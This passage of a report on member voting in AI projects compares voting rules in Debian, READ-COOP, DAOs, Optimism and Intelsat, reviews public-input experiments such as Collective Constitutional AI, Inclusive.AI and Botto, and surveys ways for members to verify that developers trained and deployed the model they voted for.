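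Debian's decision changed fairly little. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* reports that Debian added no new check and restated its existing reliance on human review. Even supporters of a ban admitted that it would have been hard to enforce, and they were relying on developers to follow it in good faith. The vote settled what developers should expect of one another, but it did not decide how anyone would train or release a model.

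### A cooperative that builds AI

READ-COOP is closer to the kind of project this report covers. It is a European cooperative that develops and runs Transkribus, which uses AI to turn images of handwritten documents into text. Universities built the service with European Union grants and set up the cooperative to take it over when the grants ended in 2019. Terras, Anzinger and colleagues (2025), in *The artificial intelligence cooperative*, describe it as the only platform cooperative they could find that had developed and hosted its own AI tools. They accept that it may be an outlier, given its public funding and specialised market.

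READ-COOP's members have nearly equal votes. With limited exceptions, European law gives each member of such a cooperative one vote, regardless of how many shares they hold. According to READ-COOP's *Become a member & co-owner of Transkribus*, an individual buys one share for 250 euros and has one vote. An institution buys between four and twenty shares and has up to five votes. An institution with eight shares has at most two votes, so the maximum appears to rise with the number of shares.

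The limit keeps the effect small. If the ten investors in the example project had five votes each and everyone else had one, the investors' share of the vote would rise from 1% to 4.8%, and buying more shares would not give them more votes.

Members of the cooperative that runs Transkribus vote on strategy and policies at an annual general assembly. Terras and colleagues, most of whom sit on the cooperative's board, report above-average attendance and voting, based on minutes and auditors' records. An independent count would be more convincing, and turnout that is above average for a cooperative is not necessarily high. The cooperative does show that an organisation with member voting can keep a specialised AI service running for years. Transkribus had processed 90 million images by October 2024.

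### Voters without the time or knowledge

Critics of equal votes argue that most people know too little to decide technical questions. Debian's experience in 2025 partly supports them, since even a body made up mostly of programmers was not ready to vote on AI models. But the proposers noticed the problem and stopped the process. Before the vote on LLMs the following year, members had months to write and compare alternatives. They also had *Debian General Resolution 2026/002* (2026), a comparison of the options produced with an LLM, which warned that it might contain errors.

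A project can also leave technical questions to specialists and let the members vote on the aims. Debian has a technical committee of up to eight developers, and the members can overrule it by a two-to-one vote. Ford also recommends delegation, together with citizens' assemblies, in which a varied group of people studies and discusses a question before deciding. These measures don't make every voter well informed. The better defence of equal votes is that large token holders and busy contributors are often uninformed too, especially about how a system affects people unlike themselves.

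Low turnout is a more serious objection because it makes renting votes cheaper. Debian's turnout is high by the standards of online organisations. In the leader election reported by Debian (2026), 347 of 1,039 developers voted (33.4%). Turnout in these elections has ranged from 27.6% in 2016 to 62.2% in 2000. The average in the 342 DAOs mentioned earlier was about 6.3%.

This difference probably has more to do with Debian's admission requirements than with equal votes. Debian's developers have all done enough work to be admitted, so the electorate includes few people with only a passing interest. The example project could not expect 40% turnout if it gave a vote to anyone who opened an account.

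An equal vote can also let an indifferent majority seriously harm a few people. One remedy is quadratic voting, and another is to require a supermajority for certain decisions, as Debian does for its founding documents. But a supermajority rule protects only minorities who want to keep things as they are. It is better not to put some harms to a vote at all. A project could promise, for example, never to publish members' private data, however many members voted for it.

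### Who belongs to the electorate

Proof of personhood shows that a voter is a distinct person, but not that they should have a vote. Debian's developers make decisions for everyone who uses its operating system. READ-COOP had 227 members in October 2024 and 235,000 user accounts, about one member per thousand accounts. Some members are institutions with many users, but most people with an account apparently have no vote.

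The principle that everyone affected should have a vote is attractive but hard to apply, because who is affected depends on what the group decides. Publishing a model's weights could harm people on the other side of the world, while keeping them private might mainly disappoint a few hundred researchers. A project would therefore have to know the outcome of a vote before it could list the voters. For a powerful AI system, that list might include nearly everyone alive.

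Opening the vote to anyone who asks would let outsiders vote, but those who join may not be the people at risk. Suppose a company that wants early access to the example project's model gets 1,001 of its employees to join. Each is a real person with one account, and together they outnumber the original members. A joining fee or a waiting period would make this harder, but it would also keep out the people with the least money and time, who may be the ones the open vote was meant to include.

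A project could instead draw a random sample from the wider public. In a sample of 200 people, the share who support a proposal would usually be within about seven percentage points of the share in the whole population. The project could pay them to study the question, which would help with turnout and knowledge. Anyone trying to buy votes could not know in advance whom to approach. But the project would need a fairly complete list of the population, and somebody would have to make sure that the draw was honest.

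A project could also give outsiders a separate vote. The Optimism blockchain, for instance, has a Citizens' House alongside its token holders. A separate chamber for people affected by an AI system could have the power to block a release without having to outvote the members on every budget. If the existing members chose who sat in it, they could fill it with people who agreed with them, so the founders, a court or a public authority would have to set the selection rule and keep the members from changing it alone.

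## Majorities, quorums and vetoes

Members with very different shares of the votes can have the same influence on a result. Suppose three blocs hold 50%, 49% and 1% of the votes, and a proposal needs 51%. The largest bloc needs the support of one other bloc to pass a proposal, and either is enough, so the bloc with 1% is as useful to it as the bloc with 49%.

### The Banzhaf index

The Banzhaf index measures this kind of influence. An analyst lists every combination of members whose votes would together pass a proposal. In each one, a member is critical if the proposal would fail without them. If *s* is the number of combinations in which member *i* is critical, that member's power is

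$$\beta_i = \frac{s_i}{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n}$$

| Blocs voting yes | Votes | Result | Critical blocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 49% | 99% | Passes | Both |
| 50% and 1% | 51% | Passes | Both |
| All three | 100% | Passes | Only the 50% bloc |
| 49% and 1% | 50% | Fails | None |

The largest bloc is critical three times and the others once each, so their power is 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. If the rule required 52% instead, the smallest bloc could no longer help anyone win, so its power would fall to zero and the other two would have half each.

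Here are the results for the example project under token voting, if the investors, the contributors and the users each vote as a bloc:

| Share of tokens needed | Investors | Contributors | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two thirds | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 80% | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 95% | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The users have 9.6% of the votes in every row, but as the threshold rises they gain power, lose all of it and then regain it. At a two-thirds threshold, they have as much power as the contributors, who hold two and a half times as many tokens.

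The index is calculated as if every combination were equally likely, which is rarely true. If investors and contributors profit from early releases and usually vote together, users have less influence than their index of 1/5 implies. The index is more useful for finding oddities in a rule, such as a bloc with many votes and no power, than for predicting results.

### Quorums and staying at home

A quorum is meant to stop a handful of people from deciding for everyone, but it can give opponents a reason not to vote. Suppose the example project uses equal votes and requires 400 of its 1,000 members to take part. If 300 vote for a proposal and 150 against, it passes. If the 150 opponents don't vote, only 300 people take part and the proposal fails. Members who don't vote because they aren't interested also help to defeat it.

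Compound avoids this problem by counting only votes in favour towards its quorum, so a vote against can never help a proposal pass. Counting abstentions is riskier because a member who abstains to stay neutral may still help a proposal reach the quorum. In mid-2025, Optimism's *Governor Update Proposal* asked token holders to stop counting abstentions towards the quorum.

A quorum can be too high to meet. In the median DAO that Pahari and colleagues studied, holders had registered only about 15% of issued tokens, so a quorum of 20% would block every proposal. A quorum counted in tokens can also let large holders effectively veto a proposal by not voting. If the example project requires a turnout of 235,000 tokens, a quarter of those that can vote, four investors can meet the quorum alone. But if all ten investors stay away, the other 990 members have to vote with three quarters of their tokens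 to meet it.

### Supermajorities

A supermajority rule makes a proposal harder to pass and easier to block. This is how many members of the example project it would take under token voting, if everyone votes:

| Share of tokens needed | Fewest members who can pass a proposal | Fewest members who can block one |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | 8 | 8 |
| Two thirds | 11 | 6 |
| 76% | 46 | 4 |

Supermajorities mostly help the investors here, although people often defend them as protection for small members. Under the two-thirds rule, six investors can block a proposal. The contributors and users can block one without investor votes only if at least 974 of the 990 vote against it.

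A project must also decide whether the two thirds is a share of the members who vote or of all members. ITSO, an organisation of states concerned with satellite communications, requires two thirds of the members "present and voting", according to its *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026). If 60 of 100 states vote, 40 votes in favour are enough. If the rule counted all members, a proposal would need 67 votes, and being absent would have the same effect as voting no.

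### When silence means yes

Most voting rules require a proposal to win enough support, but under default enactment, also called optimistic approval, a proposal takes effect unless enough people object within a set period. Members do not have to vote on routine matters, but no one can tell from the result whether those who stayed silent agreed or never saw the proposal. The veto threshold can also be higher than normal turnout. If members normally vote with 20% of the tokens and a veto needs 30%, a proposal will take effect even if every regular voter objects.

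Default enactment therefore suits decisions that the group can take back, and active approval suits those it cannot. One way to choose is to ask what should happen if nobody votes:

| Decision in an AI project | Suitable rule | Result if nobody votes |
|---|---|---|
| Small budgets, prices, settings of a hosted service | Takes effect unless blocked | The change goes ahead, and members can reverse it later |
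| Publishing model weights | Active approval by a large majority | The weights stay private |
| Continuing a risky training run | New approval at each checkpoint | The run stops |
| A short pause | A minority can start it, and it expires without a majority | The service or run continues |
| Changing the voting rules | Active approval by every electorate | The old rules remain |

A high threshold favours the status quo, which is dangerous if the project is already doing something risky. Suppose the example project needs two thirds of the tokens to stop a training run, and all the users, all the contributors and four investors want to stop it after a worrying test. They make up 994 of the 1,000 members but hold only 60.1% of the votes, so the other six investors can keep the run going.

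If the run stopped at each checkpoint until a majority approved the next stage, the people who wanted to continue would have to find the votes. Rented chips might sit idle in the meantime, and a group whose votes were needed could demand favours in return. Stopping isn't always safe, because a hospital might depend on the model or the change waiting for approval might repair a security fault. The project has to decide in advance which state is safe for each system.

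### Requiring two majorities

A project can also require a double majority, in which a proposal needs more than half of the tokens and more than half of the members. In the example project, the eight investors who could pass anything under token voting would need 493 other members to join them. The investors could still block any proposal, but now the users could too.

Under this arrangement, a proposal needs the support of both the investors, who hold most of the tokens, and the users, who are most of the people. Each of these blocs has a Banzhaf power of 1/2, and the contributors have none. Forkast's *How DAOs can avoid voter apathy — and power struggles*, an opinion piece, argues that the distribution of power inside a chamber matters less when all chambers have equal power, but this overlooks groups that are a minority in every chamber. A third chamber for contributors would give each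 group a power of 1/3 but add another veto.

Requiring two majorities makes a takeover more expensive and obstruction cheaper. At 20% turnout, someone who wants to pass a proposal against united opposition has to spend about $1.9 million on tokens and about $20,000 on rented accounts. Someone who only wants to block a proposal needs only the accounts.

If stopping a dangerous system also required both majorities, eight investors could keep it running. It seems better to require approval from both electorates to start or publish something risky, and to let either one halt it.

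### Optimism's two houses

The best-known experiment with two electorates in a DAO took place at Optimism, a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum. Other organisations use its software to run their own blockchains. The Optimism Foundation looks after the project, and the company OP Labs does much of the development.

Optimism's Token House voted by token, while its Citizens' House gave each member one vote. The *Citizens' House Overview* describes the Citizens' House as a safeguard against capture of the Token House, and the *Token House Overview* lists protection against abuses by the citizens among the Token House's goals.

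Until August 2025, an Optimism software upgrade needed 76% approval in the Token House, and then citizens had a week to veto it. In a reply to *Special Voting Cycle Roundup#39b*, a member objected that token holders decided and citizens only reacted. A veto lets citizens block an upgrade but not propose an alternative.

Citizens also had a say in retroactive funding, which pays projects for work that has already proved useful. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2026) counts four completed rounds worth over 100 million dollars. In one experiment, citizens voted on the algorithms that divided the money. Optimism ended these votes because voters found the technical and philosophical trade-offs hard to reason about. An AI project that asked its members to vote on a training method would probably have the same trouble.

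For several years Optimism tried different ways of choosing citizens. Optimism's *Governance in Season 8* (2025) replaced them with public criteria for three groups:

- **End-users.** Up to 1,000 people could register if they had proof of personhood and a record of regular activity. Optimism's *Guide to Season 8* required past citizens to have been active in three of the previous six months.
- **Apps.** At least 100 applications qualified, according to how much their programs used the network.
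- **Chains.** At least 15 blockchains qualified, according to how much revenue they contributed.

Apps and chains voted as organisations, because staff who had voted as individuals seemed to follow their own interests. Token holders were a fourth group, and each group had a veto. This gave members of small groups more influence. If all 1,000 user places were filled, each of the 15 chains had about 67 times as much weight within its group as a user had within theirs.

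From August 2025, an elected board of developers approved upgrades, and a budget board proposed how much to spend on grants. These decisions took effect unless the groups vetoed them. The veto threshold fell as more groups objected, and a vetoed proposal went to appeal. Elections and some operating budgets still needed active approval.

Optimism Foundation's *Governor Upgrade Proposal* (2025) made a substantial change by giving the project's Security Council control of the voting program. It told members to vote only if they wanted to veto the upgrade. The share in favour of a veto was 0% among chains and apps, 0.9% among users and 0.7% among token delegates, and the upgrade passed in November. Members may have been content with the upgrade, but the result would have been much the same if most of them had never heard of it.

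Optimism's *Season 9* (January 2026) reduced voters' role to holding OP Labs accountable, with vetoes over spending but no further say in directing the work. In June, *Governance Update #12* announced that the Foundation had paused the Citizens' House indefinitely. Participation there was low and falling, and the Foundation argued that its new business customers needed less protection because they could choose which upgrades to adopt or run the software themselves. It also planned to ask for control of the treasury.

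The second reason is somewhat persuasive for a company that can run its own chain, but much less so for an ordinary user. One member asked what would keep the project from drifting towards rule by the wealthy if every house weighted votes by tokens. According to the Optimism Foundation, a proposal to change the operating manual needed only 51% in the Token House. This was probably the proposal that followed the announcement.

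The Citizens' House could veto upgrades but could not prevent its own suspension. An AI project with a second chamber would need a rule against suspending the chamber without its consent, and someone outside the founding organisation who can enforce that rule.

### Votes among states

Governments have also combined weighted votes with supermajorities. Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to build a global satellite network, weighted its members' votes by their use of the system. Members also invested in the system, and under the treaty text published by JAXA, Japan's space agency, each governor's votes depend on the part of a member's investment share that comes from use.

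The United States began with 60.1% of the votes in Intelsat, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Its share could not fall below 50.5%, so it could always block a decision. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so some European countries had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the additional 12.5% fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement.

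If the Europeans voted as one bloc and the three other countries as another, the first rule gave the United States and Europe a Banzhaf power of 1/2 each and the others none. After 60 days the powers became 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, as in the example with 50%, 49% and 1%. Europe lost its veto, although everyone had the same number of votes as before. In practice Intelsat made most decisions unanimously, perhaps partly because everyone knew who would win a vote.

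New Intelsat agreements in 1973 capped the American share at 40% and created an assembly with one vote per country alongside the bodies that used weighted voting. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. It describes the plan as tentative and unfinished. The founders would be the United States and eight allies, and votes would be based on equity. The United States would have 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% in total. Another 10% would go to countries that respect the project's limits on training. Investors could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes for their equity.

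The United States could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as constraints on the model's values, deployment and the release of weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. With nine founders, any four could block a major decision.

The draft treaty attached to the plan omits the founders' condition, and this omission could undo the safeguard. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted votes as a share of voting equity, the United States would have 52 of 77 points, or 67.5%, and could make major decisions alone. The treaty's list of major decisions also omits continuing a training run. Unless the project's safety policy restricted it, the United States could decide this alone too, although the plan would give the founders' leaders access to switches that shut down the data centres.

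Forethought concedes that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible option. Forethought also expects a multinational project to be more bureaucratic than an American one and to have more difficulty keeping secrets. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doubted that such a project could stop the technology from spreading at all. AGI also has greater military value than communications satellites, so the United States might be less willing to share it.

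A bigger problem may be that the votes depend on the partners' bargaining power. For Intelsat, the United States needed other countries to accept ground stations and agree on radio frequencies. For AGI, it currently needs chips made in Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. Forethought notes that this dependence could end if the United States built up its own industry or already had enough chips. Its partners would then have less power to make it respect their votes.

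### Who writes the ballot

High thresholds rarely matter if nearly every proposal passes easily. At Compound, the average proposal received 88.6% of votes in favour and the median proposal 97.7%, according to research cited in *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026). A two-thirds rule would stop few of these proposals.

Their study covers 127,281 proposals and about 51 million votes on Snapshot from October 2020 to November 2023. On that site the author of a proposal writes the options, chooses their order and can vote. Other members can normally see the author's vote and the running total. The researchers calculated each option's share of the voting power and estimated how it varied with three features, while holding the others constant:

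| Feature of the option | Difference in its share of voting power |
|---|---|
| The author voted for it | 58.8 percentage points |
| It approves the proposal | 27.1 points |
| It is first on the list instead of second | 7.7 points |

On a ballot with two options, a gap of 58.8 points means a result of roughly 79% to 21%. The gap measures how lopsided the votes are, but it doesn't show that authors changed that many voters' minds.

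Some of the gap comes from proposal authors' own votes. In proposals where both the author and other people voted, the author's option led by 45.6 points, which fell to 29.7 when the researchers removed the author's votes. Without those votes, the lead was 42.4 points when the author's option was listed first and 17.6 when it was listed lower. In the largest financial projects, the lead with authors' votes included was only 27 to 33 points, perhaps because members with more at stake read proposals more carefully.

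In proposals with at least ten voters, the proposal's author voted first 54.2% of the time, so authors picking the option that is already winning is unlikely to be the full explanation. Authors could still have learned from a forum discussion what others wanted. Unpopular ideas are often dropped in such discussions, and a good proposal attracts votes whoever writes it. The study is observational and cannot separate these explanations from deference to the author, and its data end in 2023.

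Balietti and colleagues suggest reporting the author's votes separately, putting options in random order where possible, and hiding the running total until voting closes. These changes are easy and worth making, but the author still chooses the options.

That choice gives the author power even when voters are well informed and ignore the author's opinion. Suppose the typical member of the example project wants to spend 1 million dollars on safety tests, and the current budget is zero. A testing company that can put a single figure on the ballot could ask for 1.9 million and win, because 1.9 million is closer than zero to what the member wants. The worse the result of a no vote, the more the author can ask for. A ballot that offers only release this month or release next month also leaves opponents of release with no option to vote for.

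Debian's low bar for adding options limits this power. Optimism's members depended much more on the Foundation. In *Petition*, getty.gfxlabs.eth had earlier complained that members relied on it even to create proposals. In late 2025, Optimism's *Governance Update #11* reported that the Foundation had delayed a plan to let anyone make proposals subject to its veto. In a reply to Optimism's *Guide to Season 9* (2026), the delegate GFX Labs said that the "community-led" grant programmes the Foundation was now ending had really been led by the Foundation, which set their goals and kept changing them.

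## Turning votes into changes in a model

A vote on how an AI model should behave, unlike one on Compound's interest rates, takes effect only after people use the result to train the model, and in doing so they can alter what voters chose.

### From the ballot to the training run

Suppose the members of the example project vote that its model should not help anyone commit fraud. That sentence is too vague to train on. One way to make it usable is constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The developer writes a list of principles. A model then produces two answers to the same request, and an AI system picks the one that better fits a principle. The developer uses many such choices to train the model to prefer that kind of answer. The other common way is to have people compare the answers themselves, which produces preference data. Members can read written principles,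 but Allen and colleagues point out that the values in human feedback are often implicit, which makes them hard to control or even describe.

An engineer's choice of wording, which the members did not vote on, can greatly change what the model does. For example, "choose the answer that is less useful to a fraudster" would push the model to refuse a bank employee who wants sample scam emails for a staff course, while "choose the answer that a bank's fraud team would approve of" would let the model help.

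The number of principles on a subject also affects how much influence that subject has. In the original version of constitutional AI, the program draws one principle at random for each comparison. If the fraud rule is one of 50 principles, it guides 2% of the comparisons. If an editor splits it into five similar rules, together they guide about 9%.

| Step | What is still open | Who usually decides |
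|---|---|---|
| Collect proposals | Whom to invite, which statements to start with, which to remove | Organisers |
| Vote | How much agreement is enough | Organisers |
| Write principles or gather preference data | Wording, merging, the number of principles | Organisers and engineers |
| Train | The starting model, the practice requests, the balance with older goals | Engineers |
| Test | Which tests to run and what counts as passing | Engineers |
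| Report back | Whether to use the model and what to publish | The developer's managers |

Members could take back some of these choices with little effort by approving the final wording and the pass marks before training starts. The balance between old and new goals is harder to put to a vote, because engineers often have to try several settings before they find one that works.

### Collective Constitutional AI

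In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, took a public vote through all these steps. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), they asked about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography, to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" People used Polis, an open-source website for large online discussions, to vote on existing rules or add their own. They submitted about 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes, an average of 38 each, so most people voted on only a small share of the statements.

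Polis sorts participants into groups that vote alike and can rank statements by their support across all the groups, multiplying together the share of each group that agrees. If 95% of a large group and 30% of a small one support a statement, it scores 0.95 × 0.30, or about 0.29. A statement with 65% support in both groups scores about 0.42 and ranks higher, although fewer people may support it overall.

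The organisers left out statements that lacked broad agreement, merged similar ones and reworded the rest as training principles. Leaving out divisive statements protects the smaller group, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. The model will still answer questions on those subjects, and without a principle from the public, its answers depend on its earlier training and the developer's other choices.

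Anthropic found that about half the ideas in the public's list overlapped with its own. The public put more emphasis on balanced information and accessibility for people with disabilities. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) then compared a model trained on the public's principles with one trained on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as age and disability, and did equally well in language and mathematics. People found the two about equally helpful and harmless. On contentious subjects, the public's model tended to reframe the question positively rather than refuse.

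These results suggest that public input need not make a model less capable. They are weaker evidence of whether the model does what the participants wanted, because a model can score well on a bias test and still fail to follow half of their principles. Researchers could test this more directly by showing participants pairs of answers, without saying which model wrote them, and asking which answer better fits the rules they voted for.

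Anthropic chose the starting model, ran the training and decided what to release. The participants could not reject the final list or stop a release. Anthropic broke no promise, because it had presented the project as an experiment, but the participants did not have meaningful control.

The experiment had a small effect on a product. In March 2024 Anthropic said it had added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had compared the views of about 1,000 people around the world with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and had made some changes. Both companies chose which suggestions to accept.

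Allen and colleagues concluded in August 2026 that AI companies have explored such methods but not meaningfully adopted them. That is a little harsh on these two changes, but it fairly describes who holds the power. They see no strong incentive for companies to give up control of their models. They also mention difficulties in experiments funded by OpenAI, including biased selection of participants, frequent shifts in public opinion, and polarising questions on which votes are hard to combine.

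### The Inclusive.AI experiments

Collective Constitutional AI used one way of counting votes, while Inclusive.AI, one of the projects OpenAI funded, compared several. Its researchers were interested in people whom developers rarely consult. They cite Be My AI, which describes pictures to blind people and caused an outcry when it would not describe human faces and shapes.

For *Inclusive.AI*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues recruited 183 people, including people with visual impairments and people from countries such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan. (The figure on the project's web page, *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI*, is 235.) Nearly three quarters had at least a bachelor's degree and about half used AI assistants almost every day, so they were probably not typical of the groups they came from.

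The participants looked at a picture that the image generator DALL·E had made from the prompt "A nurse is helping a CEO". They talked about stereotypes with a chatbot and with each other, then voted on four ways to update the model. The software randomly assigned each person to one of four voting systems. Half used quadratic voting, and the other half used what the researchers call ranked voting, although people divided tokens among the options. Under each method, either everyone received the same number of tokens or a fifth of the people received 80% of them.

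Quadratic voting reduces the effect of the unequal token distribution. A favoured participant has 16 times as many tokens as an ordinary one, but only four times as many votes if both spend all their tokens on one option. If everyone did this, the favoured fifth would cast half of the votes instead of 80%.

People who used quadratic voting rated its fairness about 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale than people who used ranked voting rated that method. People with equal tokens were much less likely to expect a surprising result than those with unequal tokens. Equal tokens also did more to make people feel that the method included their voice under quadratic voting than under ranked voting.

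Sharma and colleagues report that people rated quadratic voting with equal tokens the most democratic, but quadratic voters gave slightly lower scores for participatory democracy and civil liberties. With 23 survey measures and two features of the voting system to test, about two results would look statistically significant by chance even if neither feature had any effect. Sharma and colleagues also interpret some negative coefficients as improvements, which makes their findings on order and decisiveness hard to rely on.

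The voting method had some effect on what people chose. Among the first 102 participants, quadratic voters gave about 15% of their tokens to using more information about the user, while voters under the other three systems gave it 25% to 28%. Tracking and applying users' preferences was the most popular option on average under all four systems. These averages count each person equally, so a different option could have won once the tokens were added up.

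Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, repeated the design with 114 American internet users, about half of them Democrats and a fifth Republicans. The researchers paid each person 30 dollars. This time the subject was how GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, had interpreted a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate. The researchers took the four options from earlier pilot studies, so these participants did not write their own ballot. Here is the average share of tokens that people gave to each option:

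| Voting system | Keep the current model | More specific facts | Feedback from users | Analyse speakers' emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal | 8% | 43% | 15% | 26% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 12% | 33% | 22% | 31% |
| Ranked, equal | 12% | 39% | 19% | 29% |
| Ranked, 20/80 | 14% | 40% | 19% | 24% |

The rows add up to slightly less than 100%, presumably because some people left tokens unspent. The paper concludes that voting methods significantly influence outcomes, but "more specific facts" came first in every row. Each group had only 26 to 30 people, so the two-point gap in the second row could easily be due to chance.

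Equal tokens made people feel more politically equal, by about 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Combined with quadratic voting, they also reduced worries about unexpected results. Yet quadratic voters with the unequal distribution were the most satisfied overall, at 4.17, compared with 3.89 for quadratic voters with equal tokens. Satisfaction with a vote is therefore a poor guide to whether it shares power equally. Participants also couldn't compare systems, since each had seen only one.

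Neither study reports a change to any deployed model. In the first, participants on average agreed strongly (6.1 out of 7) that developers would use their contributions appropriately. Some were less sure, and one feared that developers would decide that meeting disabled people's needs was too much work. Some participants in the second study also doubted that developers would act on the result. Sharma and colleagues recommend government guidelines and audits to make sure they do.

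An instruction to give "more specific facts" would be hard to audit, because the developers could add one date to every answer and claim to have complied. Members who want to hold developers to a decision need to vote on something they can check, such as the share of factual claims that come with a source in a set of test answers.

### Botto and its weekly vote

Votes affect what Botto makes next. Botto is an art-making system started in 2021 by the artist Mario Klingemann and a software company. Its programs write prompts and send them to image generators, which make far more pictures than anyone could look at, so a filter selects a few hundred each week. People who hold BOTTO tokens vote on these pictures, and those who have registered more tokens get more votes. The project then auctions the winner.

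The votes train the filter to predict which pictures members will like, and they influence the wording of later prompts. Members therefore mainly steer which pictures the generators make and which ones people see. Other organisations trained the main generators, and the weekly vote does not retrain them.

According to data from Pahari and colleagues, holders had registered 34.4% of all BOTTO tokens to vote as of September 2025. That is about 41% of the tokens outside the treasury and staff allocations, and more than twice the share of issued tokens registered in the median DAO. This may be partly because people buy the token to choose pictures. The figure doesn't measure turnout, because someone can register once and never vote again.

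The filter learns from votes on pictures that an earlier version of the filter selected. If it stops showing landscapes, members can't vote for them, so the filter gets no new votes that could bring them back. Including some randomly chosen pictures each week reduces this problem. A chatbot project that trained on members' choices between answers would need a similar safeguard.

Botto's method suits art because members can judge a picture at a glance and a bad one does little harm. Judging medical advice takes knowledge that most voters lack. Token weights would also carry over into training. If the example project gathered preference data this way, its ten investors could supply 66.5% of the signal used to train the model on which answers are good.

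### Checking that the engineers did what members decided

Publishing records is the simplest check. A project can put the approved principles, each later revision and the test results on a blockchain, where nobody can quietly change them. It can also publish a hash of the training data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This lets the project commit to the data before training without revealing it. Allen and colleagues think that such records could help outside auditors and build public confidence. But engineers could publish the hash of one file and train on another.

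Members can also test the finished model. Suppose they secretly write 200 requests about fraud and compare the old and new models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. If they prefer the new model's answer 120 times, luck alone would produce a result that high only about three times in a thousand. This test is easy to run and measures what members care about. It does not show that the change came from training, because developers could instead have given the model hidden instructions each time it answered, which they can remove the next day.

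Trusted hardware gives stronger evidence. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a chip that runs a program and signs a statement of which program it ran and on what data. If a whole training run took place inside these environments, the signatures could link the approved principles to the finished weights. Allen and colleagues describe this as a highly efficient way to validate AI computations, but it requires trusting the hardware and the people who operate it. A large run uses thousands of chips, and a gap in the chain of signatures would give a dishonest engineer a chance to change the run.

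A cryptographic proof of training would require less trust. The developer would first commit to the data and weights with cryptographic fingerprints, then prove mathematically that the approved procedure produces those weights from that data. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the data. A system called ZkAudit also lets auditors ask questions later about the committed data and model, such as whether the training data included a particular set of texts. The developer would have to prove each answer.

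The main obstacle is the time and computation that proofs require. Proving a single answer from a model takes orders of magnitude longer than producing the answer. Training is harder to prove because it involves far more computation and data, takes a long time and often includes random choices. Researchers have begun to build proofs that combine many training steps, but Allen and colleagues say that the technology lags far behind what state-of-the-art models would require.

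Another approach is to accept the developer's result unless someone challenges it. The developer and the challenger each record a fingerprint of the computer's memory after every step. If they disagree, a smart contract compares their fingerprints from the halfway point. If these match, the disagreement began in the second half; otherwise, it began in the first. The contract keeps halving the disputed part until a single step remains, which it can run itself. For a trillion steps, this takes about 40 rounds. Blockchains such as Arbitrum and Optimism use this method for ordinary transactions.

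AI training doesn't fit the method well. Chips round numbers and may add them in different orders, so two honest runs can produce slightly different weights. A system called Verde makes every machine use the same order, but its referees have to run large calculations that a smart contract couldn't handle. Other researchers accept results that are close enough, and have tried this on small models. But two models with nearly identical weights can behave differently, so a dishonest developer might be able to hide a change within the permitted margin.

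A challenger must also repeat the work. Few members would spend 20 million dollars to check the example project's original training run, but some might pay 20,000 dollars to check a round of fine-tuning, where most votes on behaviour would take effect. It therefore seems sensible to make fine-tuning checkable first, even if members have to take the starting model on trust.

Allen and colleagues suggest that deposits could turn such checks into enforcement. Developers would put up money before training and lose it if they failed to prove that they had followed the vote. If ignoring the vote saves the developer *G* dollars and members have a probability *q* of catching it, the deposit *D* deters a developer who cares only about money when

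$$D > \frac{G}{q}$$

Suppose a developer would save 500,000 dollars by ignoring the vote. With a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the developer would have to deposit more than 5 million dollars, half the value of all the project's tokens. If better proofs raised the chance to nine in ten, about 556,000 dollars would be enough. Without reliable proofs, a developer who had done everything right could also lose the deposit because of a technical fault.

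Even a perfect proof of training would show only that the engineers followed the training procedure. A model trained on the fraud principle might refuse to help honest bank employees or still help a criminal who gives a cover story, so members also need behavioural tests.

Voters would also have to check that the project's servers run the model they approved. A developer could pass every other check and then serve a cheaper model, or one without the safety training. In a newer technique, the server commits to its internal calculations for each answer, and a verifier checks a random path through them. This adds only milliseconds and can catch a substituted model, but it cannot yet reliably catch a server that invents the whole record.

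## Putting money, compute and model weights under the vote

Even after members check that a model follows their vote, they depend on the people who pay for, host and maintain it. Controlling an AI project mainly means controlling its treasury, code, compute contracts, model weights, staff and legal ownership. Smart contracts can control some of these, but a vote on the rest takes effect only if somebody carries it out.

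| Lever | What a program can enforce | What depends on a person |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Paying in stages, stopping later payments | Using bank accounts, exchanging coins for ordinary money |
| Code | Recording which version members approved | Installing that version on the servers |
| Compute | Withholding payment | Starting and stopping the job |
| Model weights | Recording a fingerprint of the approved file | Keeping the file secret, deleting copies |
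| Staff | Stopping wages paid in coins | Doing the work, staying in the job |
| Legal ownership | Almost nothing | Signing contracts, granting licences, going to court |

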